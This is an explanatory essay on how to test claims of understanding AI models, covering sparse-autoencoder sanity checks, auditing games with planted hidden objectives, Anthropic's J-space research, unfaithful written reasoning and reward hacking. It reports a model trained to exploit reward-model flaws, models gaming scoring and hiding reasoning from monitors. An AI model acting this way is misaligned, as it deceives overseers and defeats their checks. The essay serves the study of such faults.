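Outsiders struggle to check many statements about how AI systems work, not only perplexity figures. A claim to understand a system is a statement that someone can explain, predict or deliberately change its behaviour, within a stated scope. Andreessen Horowitz's claim about black boxes named no method, model or result, which left nothing to test. A more specific claim can face six questions, listed roughly from the easiest to pass to the hardest:

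1. Does the claim state which model and which behaviour it covers?
2. Does the explanation predict new cases better than a simple rule does?
3. Does changing the part it names change the behaviour as predicted?
4. Does the method find nothing where there is nothing to find?
5. Do rival explanations fit the evidence equally well?
6. Can outsiders use the method to find a fault that someone has planted?

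### Scope and prediction

"We know how the model adds" could cover single digits, sums of any length, or every word problem that involves addition. If researchers don't say which, they can dismiss any failure as outside the claim. A testable claim would be that a specific feature in a specific model predicts whether the model will refuse a request written in English.

Suppose the researchers then report that the feature predicts refusals with 90% accuracy on requests they hadn't used to develop the explanation. That sounds good, but if the model refuses only 15% of requests, anyone who always guesses "it will answer" is right 85% of the time. A fair measure is how many of the simple rule's errors the explanation removes:

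share of errors removed = (accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

This gives 0.05 / 0.15, so the explanation removes only a third of the errors. If the model refused half of all requests, the baseline would be 50% and the same 90% accuracy would remove four-fifths of the errors.

A sparse autoencoder normally learns a direction inside an AI model for each feature and the kinds of text that activate that feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with a demanding baseline, versions trained so that one of these two parts stayed random or close to its random starting point. The researchers used two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and scored every version on the field's standard measures, where 1 is perfect.

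| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained | Shortfall removed by full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the model's activations | 0.79 | 0.85 | 29% |
| How well a language model can explain the features | 0.87 | 0.90 | 23% |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 | 10% |
| Making targeted changes to what the model recalls | 0.73 | 0.72 | None |

The near-tie shows that a high score on these measures is poor evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses. It doesn't show that trained features are meaningless, because "partly random" is a slightly harsh description of the least restricted version. Its directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points, but learning could still account for up to 36% of each direction's squared length.

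### Changing the named part

An internal feature can predict a model's behaviour without causing it. Similarly, yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but cleaning them doesn't reduce the risk of cancer. Researchers therefore also need to change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Neel Nanda describes such an experiment in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited on one of its papers. He and two junior researchers studied Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. When the model read ambiguous sentences, they often found internal patterns linked to Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean". If these patterns help the model work out what kind of text it is reading, suppressing them should make it miss jokes.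 The model normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the researchers suppressed the patterns, it praised eggs as a nutritious breakfast.

The researchers ran six prompts 50 times each, and the model recognised the context less often when they suppressed the patterns. However, they had picked the prompts by hand, and Nanda warns that it is always difficult to rule out that such a change breaks the model. To help rule this out, researchers can check that a change of the same size in a random direction doesn't have the same effect, and that the intended change doesn't affect unrelated abilities.

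A precise and successful change doesn't prove that researchers have found the model's own concept. In the comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, the partly random features worked as well for targeted changes as the fully trained ones. Each sparse autoencoder had more than 70,000 features, so perhaps a few directions are close enough to something useful whether or not training put them there.

### Searching where there is nothing to find

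In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested programs that highlight the parts of a photograph that supposedly led a network to its answer. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. Some of the programs still produced nearly the same pictures. These programs were mostly tracing the edges of objects, which looked convincing because a person would expect a bird-recognising network to rely on a bird's outline. Other programs passed the test because their pictures changed as the network lost what it had learned.

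Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had randomised. A second language model read examples of text that activated a feature and wrote an explanation of it. It then used the explanation to judge whether marked words in other examples activated the feature. The more often it was right, the higher the feature's score.

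In the largest model, features from the trained and randomised networks got similar scores, but in the smallest, features from the randomised networks scored lower. As a further control, the researchers replaced each word with new random noise every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the score was measuring something real, but it could be structure in the language rather than anything the network had learned. For example, even an untrained network can have a feature that responds only to the word "serendipitous", and such a feature is easy to explain.

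Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. This didn't happen in the randomised networks, and the researchers don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. Citing their result as proof that the features are imaginary is the same kind of error as citing a high score as proof that they are real.

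### Rival explanations

More than one explanation can pass all these tests. For example, a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 might check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it might check for "first 1, second 0" and for "first 0, second 1", and accept either. Both procedures give the same answers for all four possible input pairs, so testing the network's answers can't show which one it uses.

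Looking inside the network doesn't always separate them either. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions like this one and listed every candidate explanation, which is possible only at that size. They found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, one part could have several interpretations, and several procedures could match the same internal activity. Larger networks have many more possible explanations, and researchers usually publish the first good one they find.

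How much it matters that two explanations of a model differ depends on what they are for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that prediction and control may be enough for practical purposes, and two different explanations could both provide them. But if one explanation implies that a model is honest and another implies that it is honest only when its input suggests that it is being watched, a developer has to look for a situation in which they predict different behaviour.

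### Finding planted faults

Researchers can test a method against a known answer by building the answer into the test data. Korznikov and colleagues did this with artificial data made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, some features were common and most were rare. All four kinds of sparse autoencoder reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variation. But three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. This is worrying for safety work because a dangerous intention that a model seldom acts on would be a rare feature.

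The best-known test with a planted fault in a real language model is an auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. For instance, it learned that reward models give recipes higher ratings for including chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Four teams who didn't know this looked for anything worrying in the model and tried to find the cause. Three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team, which didn't, could only send the model questions and couldn't see its weights or training data.

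Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%, so more games would be worth running. The teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, tricks to draw out the model's objective, and searches of its training data. Their success shows that an audit with good access can work, but it doesn't show that anyone understood how the model pursued its objective.

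The teams also knew they were examining a model that might be faulty. In practice, most models may not have the fault, and then false alarms matter a great deal. Suppose a method flags 90% of faulty models and 10% of clean ones, and 50 models in 1,000 have the fault. It will flag 45 faulty models and 95 clean ones, so only about a third of its alarms will be correct. A good test therefore includes clean models, without the auditors knowing which ones they are.

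### The network that learned to add

The most completely understood trained transformer is probably a tiny one that Nanda and colleagues analyzed in 2023. It had learned to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. A 12-hour clock works similarly, since five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

The network had in effect built several clocks. It turned each number into an angle and combined the angles of the two numbers, a and b, with a rule from trigonometry:

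cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

Here w sets how far around the circle each step goes, and the network used only a few values of w. It then scored each possible answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over those values. The total is highest when c is the correct remainder, because every cosine is then 1.

This explanation did well on the tests. It covered one task with only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers could check every one. The network failed when they removed the few values of w that the explanation named, but it still worked when they removed everything else.

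Later researchers had to correct the broader conclusions people drew from it. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that slightly different networks learn to average the two points on the circle instead of multiplying them. The clock explanation was therefore sound for the original network but not for networks in general. The explanations also left part of the computation vague. In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues worked out that the neurons in one layer of the second type of network approximate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles.

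Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring how complete such an explanation is by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Anyone can prove the adding network's accuracy by running all 12,769 inputs, without understanding how it works. Someone who does understand it should be able to write a shorter proof. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. But small unexplained errors accumulated along the proof and weakened the guarantee.

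Checking every input to a large language model is impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts that are only ten tokens long. A proof would therefore have to rely on understanding the model, and nobody is close to writing such a proof for a commercial chatbot.

### Anthropic's "global workspace"

Researchers are now making much larger claims about commercial models. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude models have a small set of internal representations that they can report on and reason with, while most of their processing happens outside this set. They compared this with global workspace theory, which holds that we become conscious of information when it enters a shared space that many mental processes can read.

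Researchers made a tool called the Jacobian lens to find these representations. For each token, it estimates how much a small change inside the model would raise the chance that the model says that token, now or later, averaged over 1,000 samples of text. At any point, it gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say. The part of the model's activity made up of a few such words at a time, which the researchers call the J-space, accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

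The paper states its scope fairly carefully. Most of its results concern Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it takes no position on whether the model has subjective experiences. The publicity was less careful. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) noted that the paper uses the word "conscious" over 200 times. Anthropic's public summary says that a Claude model prevented from using its J-space "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". In the experiments, the model lost nearly all its ability to answer questions that need a hidden intermediate step, but it did much better with maths problems when it could write out its working.

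The strongest evidence comes from changing the named part. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude must first think of a spider. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, its answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this kind of swap in several ways:

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the predicted answer came top |
|---|---|
| The hidden step in 50 questions (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 54% |
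| The same (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) | 70% each |
| A country, month, animal or number in 16 kinds of question | 40%, or 53% at double strength |
| Only the part of a concept inside the J-space | 61% |
| Only the part outside it | 28% |
| Only the part outside it, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The last three rows are a good control. The researchers had located these concepts without the lens. Most of each concept's activity was outside the J-space, yet the small part inside had most of the effect. The researchers also predicted what a swap would not change. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude named the wrong language and gave the wrong word for "hello", but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

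The claim does less well at predicting new cases. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell in advance whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space. But the claim did pass one test suggested by outsiders. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory, asked whether ambiguous input would produce an all-or-nothing response, as it does in the brain. In an analysis added after Dehaene and Naccache drafted their review, the researchers fed the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while layers from about 38% of the way through the model switched sharply to one country or the other.

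Nanda considered the rival explanation that "France" and "Paris" share a general Frenchness, so that swapping France for another country changes the answer directly and Claude isn't reasoning in steps. The Anthropic researchers had found that swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. But when Nanda's team repeated the experiment on Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better, so the rival explanation may be right for that model. His team reproduced several other results but failed to reproduce those on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of its own mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. The evidence is therefore good for the Claude models but only suggestive for language models in general.

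The lens also did well on planted faults. In a model that Anthropic had trained to score well with flawed reward models, it showed the words "reward" and "bias". This impressed Nanda because the original task had taken many researchers a while. He cautioned that narrow training can leave a model thinking about its training topic all the time, making planted faults easier to find than natural ones. The test was also weaker than the auditing game because the researchers knew what they had planted.

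The researchers' most ambitious test was to use the theory to design a new kind of training. If Claude thinks with words it might say later, then training it to talk about honesty when someone interrupts it should make it more honest when nobody does. After this training, Claude Haiku 4.5's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 in a test on made-up software bugs. When the researchers removed the J-space concepts that the training had added, the score rose to 0.22, while the same removal made no difference to the untrained model. A second test gave a less clear result, because removal raised the trained model's deception score by 0.18, to 0.23, but also raised the untrained model's by 0.10. Nanda added that other theories could have inspired the same training, so its success is only modest support for this one.

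The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* objects that the J-space is an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". The objection has force if the claim is about consciousness, because swapping words can't show whether Claude experiences anything. It doesn't apply to the narrower claim about reasoning, because the swaps could have failed, and many did. Nanda, who separates the two claims, was persuaded that models have a kind of working memory but gave no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace. Dehaene and colleagues disagree among themselves about how much the resemblance means.

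### Claims about what a model does

Many claims about AI are based on its behavior, not its internal workings. For example, researchers may say that a model schemes, based on what it wrote or did in a test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares such research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Herbert Terrace's team at Columbia University taught signs to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky and at first thought he was making sentences. When Terrace studied the videotapes, he saw that Nim was often repeating signs his teachers had just made.

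Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming risks the same mistakes, such as relying on striking anecdotes, attributing human motives too readily, and working without a clear theory of what would count as scheming. A safety researcher can fairly reply that one well-documented case, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, proves that a behaviour is possible. But a single case doesn't show how often a model behaves that way or why. To find out, researchers need a comparison, such as how often the model breaks a rule when it has nothing to gain, or when nothing in its instructions hints that it should.

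Researchers can also test whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer, by changing something that the reasoning ought to mention. In 2025 an Anthropic team slipped hints about the correct answer into test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In earlier Anthropic work mentioned by Dehaene and colleagues, a model was asked how it had added two numbers and gave an explanation that had little to do with its actual method, much as people often explain themselves wrongly.

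Written reasoning is more trustworthy when a model can't do the task without it. Nanda notes that writing out steps lets a model perform a longer chain of reasoning, so on the hardest tasks it has to write down its intermediate results. An auditor can check whether a model needs the written steps by making it answer immediately. If it fails, it probably relied on the steps, although it may still have left something out of them. If it succeeds, the steps may not have contributed to its original answer.

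This safeguard weakens as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. OpenAI says this wasn't intentional, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder.

Even a count of successes and failures depends on choices that a single number doesn't show. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026, METR gave three incompatible figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and didn't consider them robust.

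Testers can disagree about a model's success rate simply because they use different scoring rules. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 properly, passes 30 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and fails 20. Its success rate is 50% if exploiting the flaw counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 71% if the testers discard those attempts. Each figure measures something different. The first measures how often the model solves tasks honestly, and the second measures how often it can get a passing mark by any means. Readers learn more from several figures, with the reason for each, than from one, although a single figure makes a better headline.

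### Rules for reporting

These tests work only if researchers report enough for others to judge the results. They should preregister their predictions and attach a probability to each one, so that others can later calculate how well calibrated they are. A company might write:

> We predicted, with 80% confidence, that our method would find at least 45 of 60 faults planted by an outside team in copies of this model. It found 42 and raised false alarms on 3 of 60 clean copies. We sell this method. We have not tested it on faults that arise naturally.

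The company missed its target, but the statement is still informative. The 42 successes suggest that the true detection rate for faults of this kind is between about 57% and 80%. Readers also learn who profits from a favourable result and what the evidence doesn't cover.

A result can be right even if the people reporting it have an interest in it. Anthropic paid for the workspace research, chose its reviewers and benefits if people think it understands its models. It also published the reviewers' doubts and gave Nanda, who works for a competitor, an early draft that let him try to reproduce the results. All of this is public, so readers can weigh it.

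When a claim turns out to be false, whoever made it should correct it in the same place and tell the people who relied on it. There is no known correction of this kind for the black-box claim. A correction takes little effort, and correcting small errors promptly gives others a reason to believe the remaining claims.

### Whether the tests are too strict

Interpretability is a young science, and some researchers may worry that tests like these would make people abandon good ideas too early. Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to miss some important things and produce many false positives, but he says that basically no existing interpretability technique is reliable enough to help in every investigation. He still wants to use it on Google's Gemini models to suggest possibilities that an investigator hadn't considered. Researchers would have no methods to work with if they had to wait for one that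 passed all six tests.

Medicine offers some support for this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. They could observe that it relieved pain without knowing the mechanism. Similarly, an AI company can use a tool it doesn't fully understand, as long as it claims only what it has tested. axrlab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* suggests that a program could monitor the J-space and change a harmful output before the model produces it. The author, who is building something similar, would need to show how many harmful outputs the program stops and how many harmless ones it spoils, but not that the J-space is a global workspace.

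The strictness of the testing should therefore depend on how the result will be used. An investigator who uses a method to get ideas can tolerate many false leads, because she will check each one. A developer who relies on the same method in a safety case needs to know how often it misses a fault, and should want every test on the list. Researchers can work without written predictions if they label the work as exploratory, as Nanda did with the Qwen patterns.

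Most of the checks also need few resources. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their baselines in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Nanda's team built a Jacobian lens from 25 short samples of text instead of 1,000, and built one for a model about 15 times larger than their first in roughly an hour on eight processors. Blind audits with planted faults need much more, since they take up skilled people's time and require a model trained for the purpose. A small research group can't be expected to run one for every paper, but a company that spends billions of dollars on a model can afford one before it tells a government that it understands the model.
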